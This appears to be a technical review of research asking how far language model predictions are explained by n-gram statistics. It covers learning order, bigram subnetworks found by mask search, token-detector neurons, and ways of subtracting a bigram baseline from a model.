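The 5-gram estimate uses four words of context and backs off to fewer when the sequence is missing from the corpus. To calculate the similarity, Michaelov and colleagues averaged the preceding words' vectors, which came from a separate program, and took the cosine similarity between this average and the candidate word's vector. They fitted the weights separately for each model at each stage, using the same weights for all words within a stage. R² was almost the same on words left out of the fitting, so the formula can forecast a model's predictions, unlike the best of several hundred rules.

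Similarity is close to an n-gram statistic. A candidate's dot product with an average of word vectors is the average of its dot products with the individual vectors, so for a given sentence, similarity ranks candidates exactly as a sum of entries from a fixed table of word pairs would. It works like a set of skip-trigrams that ignore the current token. But it is not itself an n-gram statistic, so the R² figures overstate what n-grams alone can do.

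The choice of test words matters too. Michaelov and colleagues took sentences from a web corpus and kept a word only if

- it was a single token in every model,
- it came fifth or later in its sentence,
- the sentence began with a capital letter and had no other capitalized words,
- a classifier rated the sentence as very unlikely to be toxic, and
- the sentence appeared in none of the models' training data.

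This left 77,999 words for the main analysis, none of them names. The test therefore excludes names that counts of short word sequences predict correctly, such as "Obama" after "Barack", as well as names they get wrong, such as "Rome" after a sentence about the Colosseum. The models also had only one sentence of context. In a longer document, they could have used earlier paragraphs, which a 5-gram table can't, so R² would probably have been lower.

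The paper's headline result is that the formula explains up to 98 percent of the variance. Peak R² ranges from 0.86 to 0.98 depending on the model and occurs early in training, when the models' predictions mostly follow word frequency. The formula fits well at that stage because it contains a unigram table, and the model is nearly a unigram table itself. R² then drops sharply. It levels off in models with fewer than about half a billion parameters and ends up lowest in the largest ones, though it never falls below 0.5. The relevant figure for interpreting a large, fully trained model is about half the variance.

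The half that the formula misses is unlikely to be mostly noise. Michaelov and colleagues also trained small Pythia, Mamba and RWKV models on the same text, and from step 80 onward the log-probabilities of any two models had a correlation of at least 0.93 (an R² of at least 0.86). If large models agree as closely as these small ones, most of what the formula misses is something that networks learn in common.

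### The order in which models learn n-grams

The weights in the formula change in the same order in every model. The weights on word frequency and similarity rise first, while the 5-gram weight stays near zero or dips slightly below it. Then the frequency weight falls and the 5-gram weight rises, before both begin to level off. When Michaelov and colleagues looked at each n-gram length separately, the correlations peaked in order of length, from unigrams to 5-grams. In larger models, the correlations with the shortest n-grams fell further after their peaks.

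An earlier study, *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2023), found a similar progression in five training runs. It tracked the surprisal of a million tokens that the models hadn't trained on. The models learned frequent tokens earlier and were less likely to forget them later, and the effect was stronger for tokens with high n-gram probabilities. The paper describes training as early n-gram learning followed by slow improvement on the rarer n-grams.

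*N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) reports that Pythia's correlation with bigram and trigram probabilities peaks early in training, at around step 1,000. By then the models have read about 2 billion of their 300 billion training tokens. The paper also compares the models with human readers, who spend less time on predictable words. Pythia's surprisals matched reading times best at about the point where they most resembled n-gram surprisals, and the match got worse as training continued. For surprisals from unigram and bigram tables, the match did not get worse when the tables came from larger corpora. The reading times thus provide some outside evidence that models resemble short n-grams less later in training.

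Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, tested Pythia on artificial text. They counted unigrams and bigrams in the Pile, Pythia's training corpus, and used each table of counts to generate nonsense sequences of about 2,000 tokens. The best possible predictor of each sequence is the table that generated it. That table's average surprisal is 2.89 bits per byte for unigram text and 2.04 for bigram text, so knowing the current token removes about 30 percent of the uncertainty that remains when only token frequencies are known.

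Pythia's loss on these sequences fell to a low point between steps 64 and 256, first for unigram text and then for bigram text. It rose until about step 1,024 and then, in the larger models, fell again. Belrose and colleagues suggest that the rise is a kind of forgetting, in which more sophisticated features crowd out the early statistics. The second fall must come from the model working out the statistics from the sequence itself, because late in training the 12-billion-parameter model's loss decreases from the beginning of a bigram sequence to its end. A fully trained model can therefore do well on bigram text without relying on a stored bigram table.

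KL divergence shows the same pattern without this complication, because it compares a model's predictions directly with the table's. Belrose and colleagues tracked it for the Pythia models throughout training. Michaelov and colleagues interpret the results as showing that the models' predictions first moved closer to unigram and bigram predictions and then moved away from them.

Belrose and colleagues also offer a reason why training would pick up short n-grams before long ones. They represent each token as a long list of zeros with a single one that marks which token it is. Multiplying the entry for "Barack" at one position by the entry for "Obama" at the next, and averaging over a corpus, gives the frequency of "Barack Obama". Averages of such products are called moments, and Belrose and colleagues proved that every n-gram frequency is such a moment and vice versa. They expanded a network's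 expected loss as a Taylor series, in which each term multiplies a moment by a derivative of the loss. A term that involves k entries is divided by k factorial, so the terms for long n-grams are tiny at the start of training. The researchers present this as a motivation rather than a proof, since it assumes that the higher derivatives are reasonably well behaved.

Nguyen's distances show a similar pattern. For rules with up to four tokens of context, the distance between the model and its closest rule eventually started to grow, while for rules with six or seven tokens it was still shrinking at the end of training. Overtraining seems to strengthen this pattern. When he trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model for ten passes over TinyStories, its predictions from short contexts eventually got worse, even on the stories it had trained on. He takes this to mean that the model was using up capacity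 to memorize long passages.

A trained model's predictions differ from the bigram table even when its whole input is a single token. Nguyen gave each of the 22,800 distinct tokens in TinyStories on its own to a normally trained model and to a model that could use only one token of context during training. The normal model's predictions were much further from the bigram table. This makes sense, because in training it almost never had to predict from one token alone. Both models matched the table least well on rare tokens.

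### Longer matches and better use of short contexts

A 5-gram table may be too weak a baseline. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) removes the limit on length. Its ∞-gram model finds the longest ending of the prompt that occurs anywhere in the corpus and predicts from whatever followed it there. With 360 billion tokens of the Pile as its corpus, the model gave the correct next token a probability above one half for 47 percent of the tokens in new documents, compared with 29 percent for a 5-gram model. For more than half of the tokens, all the matching passages in the corpus were followed by the same token, and accuracy in those cases was 75 percent.

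These percentages measure agreement with human text, so they don't show how often the ∞-gram model agrees with a neural one. Liu and colleagues came closer to measuring that by having several models, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2, continue documents from the Pile. The ∞-gram model predicted the machine-written text about as well as it predicted human text. When the models always chose the most probable token, the larger ones produced text that had slightly longer matches in the corpus and agreed slightly more often with the ∞-gram model's predictions. This fits the finding that larger models move away from short n-grams, since they could be relying more on long ones.

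The ∞-gram model was good at finishing long words such as "hippopotamus", common phrases, and names such as "Trinity College". It was poor at recalling facts, for example when predicting the first token of a name, as in the Colosseum prompt.

The counts also contain information that the neural models lack. With counts from a corpus of 1.8 trillion tokens, averaging the two sets of predictions with suitable weights lowered Llama-2-70B's perplexity from 4.65 to 3.95, a reduction of 0.16 nats. Where Llama-2 gave the correct token almost no probability, the ∞-gram model was right more than 20 percent of the time. This complicates subtracting the statistics from a model, because the model lacks some of the information being subtracted.

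The ∞-gram model's simplicity is also debatable. Its rule fits in one sentence, but its index for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens takes up 10 terabytes. When the match is sixteen tokens long, the prediction amounts to finding a nearly identical passage and reading off the next token. Finding that a language model's output matches such a passage helps us trace memorized text, but we learn little from it about general patterns.

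Counting also misses much of what a short context can predict. *What's in a Tree?* (Das, Cagnetta and colleagues, 2026) compared many kinds of predictors on TinyStories, giving them all the same contexts of at most about 30 tokens. Several neural designs, including GPT-2, Llama and Mamba, converged on the same loss, which suggests that they were close to the best possible. The counting methods had higher loss as the contexts grew longer. Since every method had the same context, the gap must come from how well each one generalizes to unseen sequences.

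Das and colleagues then built models called tree-grams, which merge the vectors of neighboring tokens step by step to produce a single prediction. These matched the neural models on contexts of up to about seven tokens and did better than all the counting methods. But a tree-gram has embeddings, MLPs and layer normalization, so it is itself a small neural network that would need interpreting. Subtracting a table of counts from a language model will therefore still leave many regularities that span only a few words, such as which kinds of words can follow each other.

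### Does the first premise hold?

The first premise was that simple statistics reproduce much of what language models predict. This is fair for the whole family of statistics but overstated for the bigram table, which is the easiest to calculate and remove. Its top prediction matches the model's for less than a third of the tokens in children's stories and about a quarter in Wikipedia. Plain n-grams with a fixed backoff rule raise this to 57 and 44 percent. Only rules selected with hindsight reach two thirds or more, and on Wikipedia this takes the full set, including wildcards. These higher figures don't apply to a proposal that removes only bigrams.

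Low agreement also doesn't mean the network lacks the bigram table. One part of the model may compute bigram predictions that other parts override, as Chang and Bergen's bigram subnetworks suggest. Conversely, matching outputs may be a coincidence, as in the Eiffel Tower example.

The evidence on model size is mixed. Nguyen compared models with 160 million, 420 million and 1.4 billion parameters after one pass over Wikipedia. Agreement with the bigram table fell slightly, from 25.9 to 24.3 percent, while agreement with the best of all rules, selected here by variational distance, rose slightly, from 63.8 to 65.0 percent. Selecting a rule for each prediction may hide a change that a single formula would reveal. Michaelov and colleagues used a single formula and found a clear decline in the largest models.

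Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, also found that a fixed 5-gram model matched a larger model less closely than a smaller one. They used 3,085 unfinished sentences, such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a". A 5-gram model can use only the last four words of this sentence, which don't include "bees". Across all the sentences, the rank correlation between 5-gram scores and model probabilities was 0.57 for the Pythia model with 70 million parameters and 0.44 for the one with 2.8 billion. The 5-gram counts came from Wikipedia rather than Pythia's training corpus, which may have lowered both figures but doesn't obviously explain the difference between them. Removing duplicate documents from the training data also weakened the correlation, especially in small models, so part of the n-gram-like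 behavior seems to come from text repeated across the training data.

All of these models are small by 2026 standards, and all are base models, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions or reason at length. The 2026 studies of reading times and unfinished sentences still used Pythia, a model family from 2023. There appear to be no published measurements of the same kind for instruction-tuned or reasoning models, and the percentages may well be lower for them. Nguyen expects that a request such as a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics requires far more than matching tokens to counts. But a long chain of reasoning repeats many phrases and symbols, which could make some of its tokens easy to predict with n-grams.

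The lack of data isn't due to a major technical obstacle. Developers rarely publish their training text, but an exact copy may not be necessary. Michaelov and colleagues repeated their analysis with n-gram counts from a corpus the models hadn't trained on, and R² barely changed.

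## Which parts of the network make bigram predictions

Chang and Bergen found a small set of weights in Pythia 1B that makes predictions close to those of a bigram table. The full model's surprisals have a correlation of 0.632 with the table's. The correlation rose to 0.959 when Chang and Bergen set almost everything outside the set to zero. The set contains 1.4 million weights, which is 0.17 percent of the model's parameters outside its embeddings.

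A bigram subnetwork is a set of weights in a language model that can be made to produce bigram predictions. Bigram subnetworks are the most direct evidence for the second premise of the argument for subtraction, that identifiable parts of a network compute simple statistics. But finding one isn't enough to establish the premise, which also requires that the model itself uses these weights to make bigram predictions.

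### Searching for the weights

Chang and Bergen used a method called continuous sparsification. It leaves the trained weights unchanged and learns a mask, which has one value between 0 and 1 for each weight. The network runs with every weight multiplied by its mask value. Each mask value depends on an adjustable number m:

mask value = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m ÷ temperature))

Every m starts at 0, which gives a mask value of 0.5. The search then adjusts these numbers to minimize

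cross-entropy between the bigram table and the masked model + λ × average mask value

The first term rewards matching the table, and the second penalizes keeping weights, so a larger λ gives a sparser mask. Chang and Bergen tried values of λ from 0 to 1,000.

A weight multiplied by 0.5 is neither in the subnetwork nor out of it. Each search therefore divided the temperature by 1.001 after every step, which pushed the mask values toward 0 or 1. For example, if the temperature starts at 1, a weight with m = 0.05 has a mask value of 0.51 at first and 0.999 after 5,000 steps, even if m stays the same. Most searches ran for 5,000 to 10,000 steps, until almost all mask values were close to 0 or 1, and the last step was to round them.

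The mask covers the attention and MLP weights. The embedding matrix, the unembedding matrix and layer normalization always stay on, and in Pythia 1B they total about 200 million parameters. So the 1.4 million weights connect two large trained matrices rather than storing a bigram table by themselves.

### Size and location

Chang and Bergen searched four Pythia models and four versions of GPT-2 for subnetworks that make bigram predictions. The best subnetwork in each model correlated with the bigram table at 0.961 to 0.987, compared with 0.582 to 0.737 for the full models. The correlation stopped improving once the subnetwork had about 10 million weights, whatever the size of the model, so the subnetwork takes up a smaller share of a larger model.

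The attention and MLP weights in the subnetwork are necessary. With all of them off, only the direct path remains, and its correlation with the table is 0.628 in Pythia 1B and 0.305 in Pythia 160M. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* gives an example of the direct path promoting a wrong token. In a one-layer model, the path's largest weight from the token "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text.

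The first MLP layer contains more of the subnetwork than any other layer. In the fully trained Pythia 1B, MLPs across all layers account for 82 percent of the subnetwork and attention for 18 percent. Within attention, the value and output matrices hold nearly twice as many of the subnetwork's weights as the query and key matrices. This makes sense because queries and keys determine which tokens a head attends to, and a bigram prediction doesn't require information from earlier tokens.

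Chang and Bergen also searched copies of the models saved during training. The full Pythia 1B was most similar to a bigram table early on, but its subnetworks matched the table best more than 2,000 steps later, at around step 4,000. They conclude that the model kept learning bigrams after its overall predictions had begun to move away from the bigram table.

After that point, reaching the same accuracy required more weights. A subnetwork of 500,000 weights reached an estimated correlation of 0.949 at step 4,000 but only 0.919 at the end of training. Chang and Bergen suggest that later training partly repurposed these weights for more nuanced predictions. If so, removing the weights would also remove some of those predictions.

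### The first layer's rotation

Chang and Bergen also measured where in the network the residual stream changes from representing the current token to predicting the next one. For each layer, they fitted one linear map from the layer's activations to the input embeddings and another from the activations to the final vectors. They then calculated how far each map rotates the activations. A linear map can rotate different directions by different angles, so they took the median of the angles given by its eigenvalues. A small median angle means that the activations are close to the vectors the map takes them to.

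In GPT-2 large, the first layer accounts for much of the change from the input embeddings to the final vectors. The angle to the input embeddings rises from 0 to 56.2 degrees, and the angle to the final vectors falls from 70.5 to 46.3 degrees.

The bigram subnetworks show the same jump. In Pythia 160M's subnetwork, the first layer increases the vectors' angle to the input from 0 to 47 degrees and reduces their angle to the output from 68.5 to 34.5 degrees. Random subnetworks with the same number of weights in each part of the network rotate the vectors much less. In Pythia 1B, the subnetwork's rotation is weaker than the full model's but still clearly stronger than a random subnetwork's.

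The subnetwork also resembles the full model internally, which is some evidence for Chang and Bergen's account because the search selected only for correct outputs. This evidence is limited, however, because any weights that turn a token's embedding into a bigram prediction have to make this rotation somewhere, and the largest share of the subnetwork's weights is in the first layer.

### Removing the subnetwork

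A model might contain weights that can make bigram predictions but contribute little to its normal behavior. To check this, Chang and Bergen ran the mask search again, this time requiring the masked model to match the full model's predictions. They call the result an optimal subnetwork, the part of the model that best preserves its behavior for a given number of weights.

The sparsest optimal subnetworks made predictions closer to the bigram table than to the model they came from. Predicting bigrams is apparently an efficient way to lower the loss with so few weights.

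The two kinds of subnetwork also share many individual weights. In Pythia 1B, an optimal subnetwork with 0.93 percent of the weights contains 38 percent of the bigram subnetwork. This is 15.3 times the overlap expected by chance, even after accounting for both subnetworks favoring the same parts of the network. The overlap was above chance in all five models tested, but it varied a lot. In GPT-2 small, the optimal subnetwork contains only 14 percent of the bigram subnetwork.

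Setting the bigram subnetwork's weights to zero and leaving the rest unchanged raised the loss on 1.2 million tokens of new text about as much as removing a slightly larger optimal subnetwork, and sometimes more. Removing a random set of weights of the same size had almost no effect. Given the prompt "This is a sentence that", GPT-2 large without its bigram subnetwork produced only line breaks. With a random set of weights removed instead, it wrote fluently about the right to be forgotten in the EU.

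Ablating the subnetwork left the model unable to write at all, which shows that the weights matter but counts against the subtraction approach. If the subnetwork simply added bigram scores to the logits, removing it would make the model worse at pairs such as "Barack Obama", but the model could still use context, for instance to complete the Colosseum prompt with "Rome". The rest of the network depends on these weights because the later layers can't function without the first layer's output.

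Replacing the weights' contribution with its average, or briefly retraining the remaining weights, might do less damage than zeroing alone. The random sets are also a weak control, because many of a network's weights hardly affect its output, while a mask search selects weights that do affect it. A better control would be a set of the same size that a mask search had found for an unrelated task.

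### Finding a function or building one

A mask search can also produce a function that the network didn't have before, because the choice of which weights to keep adds information. Specifying which 1.4 million of 805 million weights to keep takes about 15 million bits, enough to list 18 likely next tokens for every token in a vocabulary of 50,000. In principle, a search could write a rough bigram table into a network that had never learned one.

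Chang and Bergen looked into this by running the search on networks whose weights were all random, and on networks that kept the trained embedding and unembedding matrices but had random layers between them. They also replaced all the layers with a single fitted linear map. The table shows the correlations with bigram surprisals. The GPT-2 small model in the table is a retrained copy.

| Model | Trained network | Everything random | Random layers, trained embeddings | Linear map, trained embeddings |
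|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.964 | 0.787 | 0.965 | 0.615 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.987 | 0.896 | 0.986 | 0.936 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.987 | 0.759 | 0.974 | 0.921 |

With trained embeddings, random layers did about as well as trained ones, so a high correlation is very weak evidence of what the layers have learned. Much of the information about which token follows which seems to be in the embeddings, and the search only needs to find a way to connect them.

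These searches had no sparsity penalty, and without one the masks typically keep about half of the weights. A search has far more freedom when it can keep 400 million weights than when it can keep one million. Sparse subnetworks had lower correlations in a completely random network than in a trained one. But Chang and Bergen don't report how well a sparse mask does when the layers are random and the embeddings are trained, which would be the most important comparison.

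They answer the objection with other evidence, arguing that arbitrary weights wouldn't show the rotation, the overlap with optimal subnetworks or the ablation results. This evidence shows that the search picks out weights the model depends on, but not that the model uses them for bigram predictions. If the first MLP's function were to convert each token into a form that later layers can use, removing its most important weights would also ruin the model, and a search could still assemble bigram predictions from them.

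Chang and Bergen explicitly do not claim that language models make intermediate bigram predictions in early layers. They acknowledge that one might consider their search too powerful a probe, and that other weights in the model may be able to perform the same function.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) give another reason for caution about mask searches. They split the weights of a small language model into about 10,000 simple components and looked for those that make the model predict "her" after "The princess lost". An ordinary search found six components that, with all the others turned off, gave "her" a probability of 0.895, compared with 0.586 in the full model.

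This seemingly complete explanation failed a stricter test, in which an adversary could turn the other components partly back on in whatever combination did the most harm. The probability fell below 0.0005. When the search had to find a set of components that could withstand such an adversary, it kept 150. Some of the extra components presumably suppress other predictions, a role that a test with everything else off can't detect. Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem affects a large fraction of earlier work on subnetworks.

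Chang and Bergen's search didn't use an adversary, and their subnetworks would fail this test anyway, because turning all the other weights back on restores the full model, whose predictions are quite different from a bigram table's. A bigram subnetwork can therefore explain at most one contribution to the model's output, and we need other evidence to tell whether the full model makes that contribution.

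### Neurons tied to particular tokens

One can also watch individual neurons while the full model runs normally. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, did this with the MLP neurons in OPT, a family of Meta models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. These neurons output exactly zero when they are off, so it is easy to tell when they are on.

They recorded which tokens turn each neuron on, using more than 5 million tokens of text. Some neurons in the first half of the network respond to only a handful of tokens, whatever came before them. To count as a token detector, a neuron had to meet two conditions:

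- It is on at least 95 percent of the time when one of its tokens is present.
- Its tokens, five at most, account for at least 95 percent of the times it is on.

The largest model has 5,351 token detectors. Most respond to variants of one word, such as "weather" with and without a capital letter.

An active neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. Voita and colleagues multiplied these vectors by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens they promote. A neuron that responds to "weather" promotes "patterns" and "conditions", and one that responds to "school" promotes "district". These neurons are very close to what the second premise describes, because each responds to one token and promotes its likely successors, like a row in a bigram table.

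More than 80 percent of the token detectors also lower the score of the token that activates them. This helps prediction because words rarely appear twice in a row. In models with tied embeddings, it would also counteract the direct path's tendency to repeat the current token.

The neurons are spread over many layers. In the 66-billion-parameter model, no single layer has detectors for more than about 1,500 tokens, but together the layers cover over 10,000. Each layer mostly covers tokens that the layers below it don't. Voita and colleagues found the same pattern for neurons that respond to particular bigrams and trigrams. These neurons would contribute to predictions from two or three tokens of context.

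This result may differ from Chang and Bergen's finding that the first MLP layer is the most important because the two studies addressed different questions in different models. A mask search finds one set of weights sufficient for bigram predictions and may miss others that do similar work. The largest OPT model also has more than sixty times as many parameters as the largest model Chang and Bergen searched. Still, if bigram predictions in large models come from thousands of neurons in many layers, removing only the first layer's contribution would leave many of those predictions in place.

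Voita and colleagues inferred what the neurons do from their weights, but later layers might cancel or transform what a neuron adds. They didn't switch the neurons off to see whether the predictions changed. The pattern also depends on how a model is built. The 350-million-parameter OPT model, which applies layer normalization at a different point from the others, doesn't show it.

### MLPs and attention

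In both studies, the weights and neurons behind bigram-like predictions are mainly in MLPs. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (Chen, Bruna and Bietti, 2024) offers an explanation for why training would put them there. It defines a distributional association as a prediction that depends only on the last token, such as "the" after "to", and in-context reasoning as combining several tokens that may be far apart. In "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to", the bigram prediction is "the", while in-context reasoning gives "Mary".

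In one artificial task, bigram statistics conflict with information from the context. Each training sequence contains a trigger token several times. Half the time, the next token is an answer that stays the same within a sequence but varies between sequences. The rest of the time, it is a noise token that is the same in all sequences. A model can therefore predict the noise token from bigram statistics but has to get the answer from the context.

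A two-layer transformer learned to predict the noise token first and the answer later. After training, it correctly gave the noise token a probability of about one half. When the researchers removed the second layer's MLP, the model gave the correct answer a probability of about 0.98. The MLP had supplied the noise token, while the second layer's attention had learned to attend to earlier copies of the answer and skip the noise. In this case, removing an MLP achieved the goal of the proposal by removing the bigram prediction and leaving the contextual one intact.

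One explanation for the order of learning comes from a theorem about a simpler model after one step of training. The MLP receives the current token directly, so it needs only a few examples to connect the trigger with the noise token. Attention initially averages over the whole context, which dilutes the signal, and it needs a number of examples roughly proportional to vocabulary size. By then the MLP has already learned the association.

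*How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) also links weights to corpus statistics. It presents theorems in which a few such statistics approximate a transformer's weights. One of them is a bigram table with an entry for each pair of tokens a and b:

P(a) × P(b | a) − P(a) ÷ vocabulary size

In the toy corpus about the cat, which has seven different words, the entry for "the cat" is 0.157 and the entry for "the slept" is −0.043. Another statistic is built from this table and captures associations between words beyond bigrams. If the theory carries over to large models, the same weights contain both bigram statistics and these associations, so removing only the bigrams would be difficult.

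The split between MLPs and attention isn't strict. When Chen, Bruna and Bietti trained a model without MLPs, attention also learned to predict the noise token, and stored this in its value matrix alongside the information about the answer.

To test the idea on real language models, they weakened the MLPs instead of removing them. They used LASER, an earlier technique from Sharma and colleagues that breaks a weight matrix into simple pieces and keeps only the largest. Given "Madrid is located in", Pythia 1B normally gives "the" a probability of 0.499 and "Spain" 0.079. After LASER, "the" fell to 0.027 and "Spain" rose to 0.300. On 100 sentences like the one about Mary and John, measured at step 14,000 of training, LASER made the correct name 12.3 times as probable as "the", up from 2.3 times.

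The discarded pieces may not have contained bigrams in particular. "The" is the most common word in English, so they may have stored word frequency instead. "The" is also a good continuation, since the full model goes on to write that Madrid is in the north of Spain. The truncated model is better at giving the short answer but isn't necessarily better at predicting text.

On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, LASER improved accuracy with one worked example in the prompt but not with the usual eight. The accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-3 rose from 56.0 to 66.1 percent with one example and fell from 82.7 to 82.3 percent with eight. Llama-3.1-8B gained 1.4 points with one example and lost 2.2 with eight. If removing statistical associations uncovered better reasoning, one would expect a benefit in both cases.

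These results are nevertheless much milder than the collapse that Chang and Bergen saw. One likely reason is that Sharma and colleagues got their improvements mainly from relatively late MLPs, whose output passes through few layers before the logits, whereas almost everything in the network uses the first layer's output.

### Is there a mechanism to remove?

The evidence supports a weak version of the second premise. Trained networks contain parts that respond to the current token and promote likely next tokens. Most of these parts are in MLPs and work together with the embeddings. The neurons that Voita and colleagues found are the best evidence that models use such parts in normal operation, because finding them didn't involve searching for weights that produce a chosen output.

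Removing a mechanism from the network to study what is left works only if the bigram machinery is separate from the rest, and evidence from language models suggests it isn't. Removing the bigram subnetwork destroys the model's performance, and training seems to reuse some of the subnetwork's weights for other purposes. A whole component could be removed cleanly only in the artificial task. There is also less evidence for longer n-grams, and it comes mainly from the neurons found by Voita and colleagues.

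To test more directly whether a model uses its bigram subnetwork as a bigram table, researchers could edit only the subnetwork's weights so that it predicts a different word after "Barack", then run the full model on many texts that contain the name. If the new word's score rose by a similar amount in every text and other predictions stayed the same, the model would be using those weights much like a table. Chang and Bergen don't report such a test.

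## What it means to subtract a mechanism

Researchers can "subtract" bigram statistics from a language model in four ways, which leave different things behind:

- Subtracting the bigram table's log-probabilities from the model's leaves a score for every possible next token.
- Keeping only the tokens that the table predicts badly leaves a smaller set of examples to study and an unchanged model.
- Removing weights or activations leaves a different network.
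- Comparing two prompts or two answers, so that the bigram contribution cancels, leaves a difference in the model's behavior.

### Subtracting log-probabilities

The verb that follows "The keys to the cabinet" should agree with "keys", but the last word before it is the singular "cabinet". The probabilities below are made up for illustration.

| Next token | Bigram table | Full model | Log-ratio |
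|---|---|---|---|
| "is" | 0.30 | 0.15 | −0.69 |
| "are" | 0.05 | 0.60 | 2.48 |
| anything else | 0.65 | 0.25 | −0.96 |

The log-ratio is the logarithm of the model's probability minus the logarithm of the table's. It measures how the rest of the context changed the prediction. Here the rest of the context made "are" 12 times as probable and "is" half as probable. The model's probabilities alone understate this effect, because they favor "are" by only four to one. The table favors "is" by six to one, so the context changed the odds by a factor of 24.

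This subtraction loses no information, since adding the table's log-probabilities back recovers the model's predictions. Averaging the log-ratios of the tokens that actually come next in a text gives the table's loss minus the model's loss.

In this example the log-ratios isolate agreement with "keys", because nothing else in the context matters. In a real text, tense, topic and style would contribute too. Agreement could also come from a simple statistic. A skip-trigram "keys … cabinet → are" or a 5-gram table containing "keys to the cabinet are" would raise "are". A larger baseline that included such statistics might leave no remainder in this example.

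The remainder also depends on the smoothing method, which sets the probabilities of pairs that never occur in the corpus. If one method gives such a pair a probability of one in ten thousand and another gives it one in a million, the two log-ratios differ by 4.6 nats, almost twice the log-ratio for "are". Michaelov and colleagues used Stupid Backoff, which multiplies the estimate by a fixed factor each time it shortens the context, so its scores don't sum to one. This hardly matters for correlations, but log-ratios average to a difference in loss only if the baseline gives probabilities that sum to one.

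### Keeping only some of the tokens

The tokens that the bigram table predicts badly include many that nothing could predict, so a researcher who skips only the well-predicted tokens will still be left with many that aren't useful to study. In the cabinet example, "are" has a surprisal of 3.0 nats under the table. A random digit in a serial number has a surprisal of 2.3 nats if all ten digits are equally likely. A filter that keeps everything above 2 nats keeps both, although we can't learn anything about the model from the digit.

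Such tokens could make up a large part of the filtered set. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) measured the loss of several Pythia models on about 10 million tokens. Losses near zero were by far the most common, but most of the average loss came from tokens with losses of about 5 to 10 bits (3.5 to 6.9 nats). Many of these tokens are probably hard for any model.

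Selecting on the model's gain over the baseline corrects this. The gain is the table's surprisal minus the model's, which equals the log-ratio for the token that came next. It is 2.5 nats for "are" and zero for the digit, which neither the table nor the model can predict.

Gain has a flaw of its own, which is that it depends on what the writer happened to write. If the text continues with the common mistake "The keys to the cabinet is", the gain is −0.69 and the filter discards the example, even though the model computed agreement exactly as before. One can avoid this by averaging the log-ratios with the model's own probabilities as weights:

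0.15 × (−0.69) + 0.60 × 2.48 + 0.25 × (−0.96) = 1.15 nats

This is the KL divergence between the model and the table. It does not depend on which word comes next, and it is still zero for the random digit. It also picks out cases where the model departs from the table and is wrong.

Michaud and colleagues filtered tokens for a related purpose, to sort a model's abilities into separate skills. For each token, they calculated the gradient of the loss, which shows how the loss would respond to small changes in the model's weights. They then clustered tokens with similar gradients, assuming that the same part of the network had predicted them. Because the method takes a lot of computation, they used only the smallest Pythia model and 10,000 tokens.

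They chose tokens on which the model's loss was below 0.1 nats, which means it gave the correct token a probability above 90 percent. This threshold removes serial numbers and other unpredictable tokens, for which the model may have no mechanism. They also expected very low losses to be more likely to depend on a single skill. They then excluded any token that completed a three-token sequence already present in the context, since the model could have copied it. Copying was so common that it might have crowded out other skills, and their early attempts to cluster these tokens had worked poorly.

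Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that the second filter isn't very comprehensive. If a story mentions "Mr. Barack Keller" and later "when Barack Keller", the second "Keller" passes the filter because the word before "Barack" has changed. The filter also leaves n-grams in place. Some clusters were fairly abstract, such as continuing a sequence of numbers, but for a model trained on TinyStories, one cluster consisted of "time" after "Once upon a". They tried to remove a mechanism that depends on the prompt while keeping simple statistics, which is nearly the opposite of the proposal.

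### Removing parts of the network

Ablation changes the network, so the remaining behavior is that of a model nobody trained. That behavior can be useless for interpretation. For example, GPT-2 large could produce only line breaks without its bigram subnetwork.

Replacing activations with their average may disrupt a model less than replacing them with zeros, but the average can be unnatural too. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, gives the example of two neurons whose joint activations always lie on a circle. Their average is the center of the circle, which no input produces.

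Other components may also compensate for the missing one. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traces how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. Certain attention heads copy the correct name to the output. When the researchers switched these heads off, backup heads copied it instead. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) reports that an earlier study by McGrath and colleagues found this kind of compensation makes up for about 70 percent of the lost effect.

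At that rate, if a head adds 2 to the logit of "Mary", removing it lowers the logit by only 0.6. The 2 is what the head contributes in the intact network, and the 0.6 is how much the logit depends on the head being there. "Subtracting the head" could mean taking away either amount.

GPT-2 small also has heads that lower the score of the correct name, and removing them makes the model better at the task. *Interpretability in the Wild* suggests that these heads may make the model's predictions less confident, which would reduce the loss when it is wrong. So if a model gives better answers after an ablation, as Pythia did when LASER weakened its MLPs, the ablation may only have made its predictions more confident, without uncovering better reasoning.

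### Comparing prompts or answers

Circuit studies usually compare two cases that share a baseline instead of estimating the baseline itself. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend measuring the logit difference, such as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A component that raises the logits of all names equally doesn't affect this difference. They also find logits a more natural unit than probabilities because the effects of different components on logits roughly add up. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

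Comparing two answers cancels the bigram contribution only if the bigram table scores both answers equally. It doesn't in the cabinet example, where the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" equals −1.79 in the bigram table and 1.39 in the full model.

Changing the prompt works better. "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet" end in the same token, so anything that depends only on the current token contributes equally to both predictions. Suppose that after "The key to the cabinet" the model gives "is" a probability of 0.60 and "are" 0.02. The logit difference ("are" minus "is") is then −3.40, compared with 1.39 for the plural prompt. We can rule out a bigram explanation for this change of 4.79 without estimating a bigram table.

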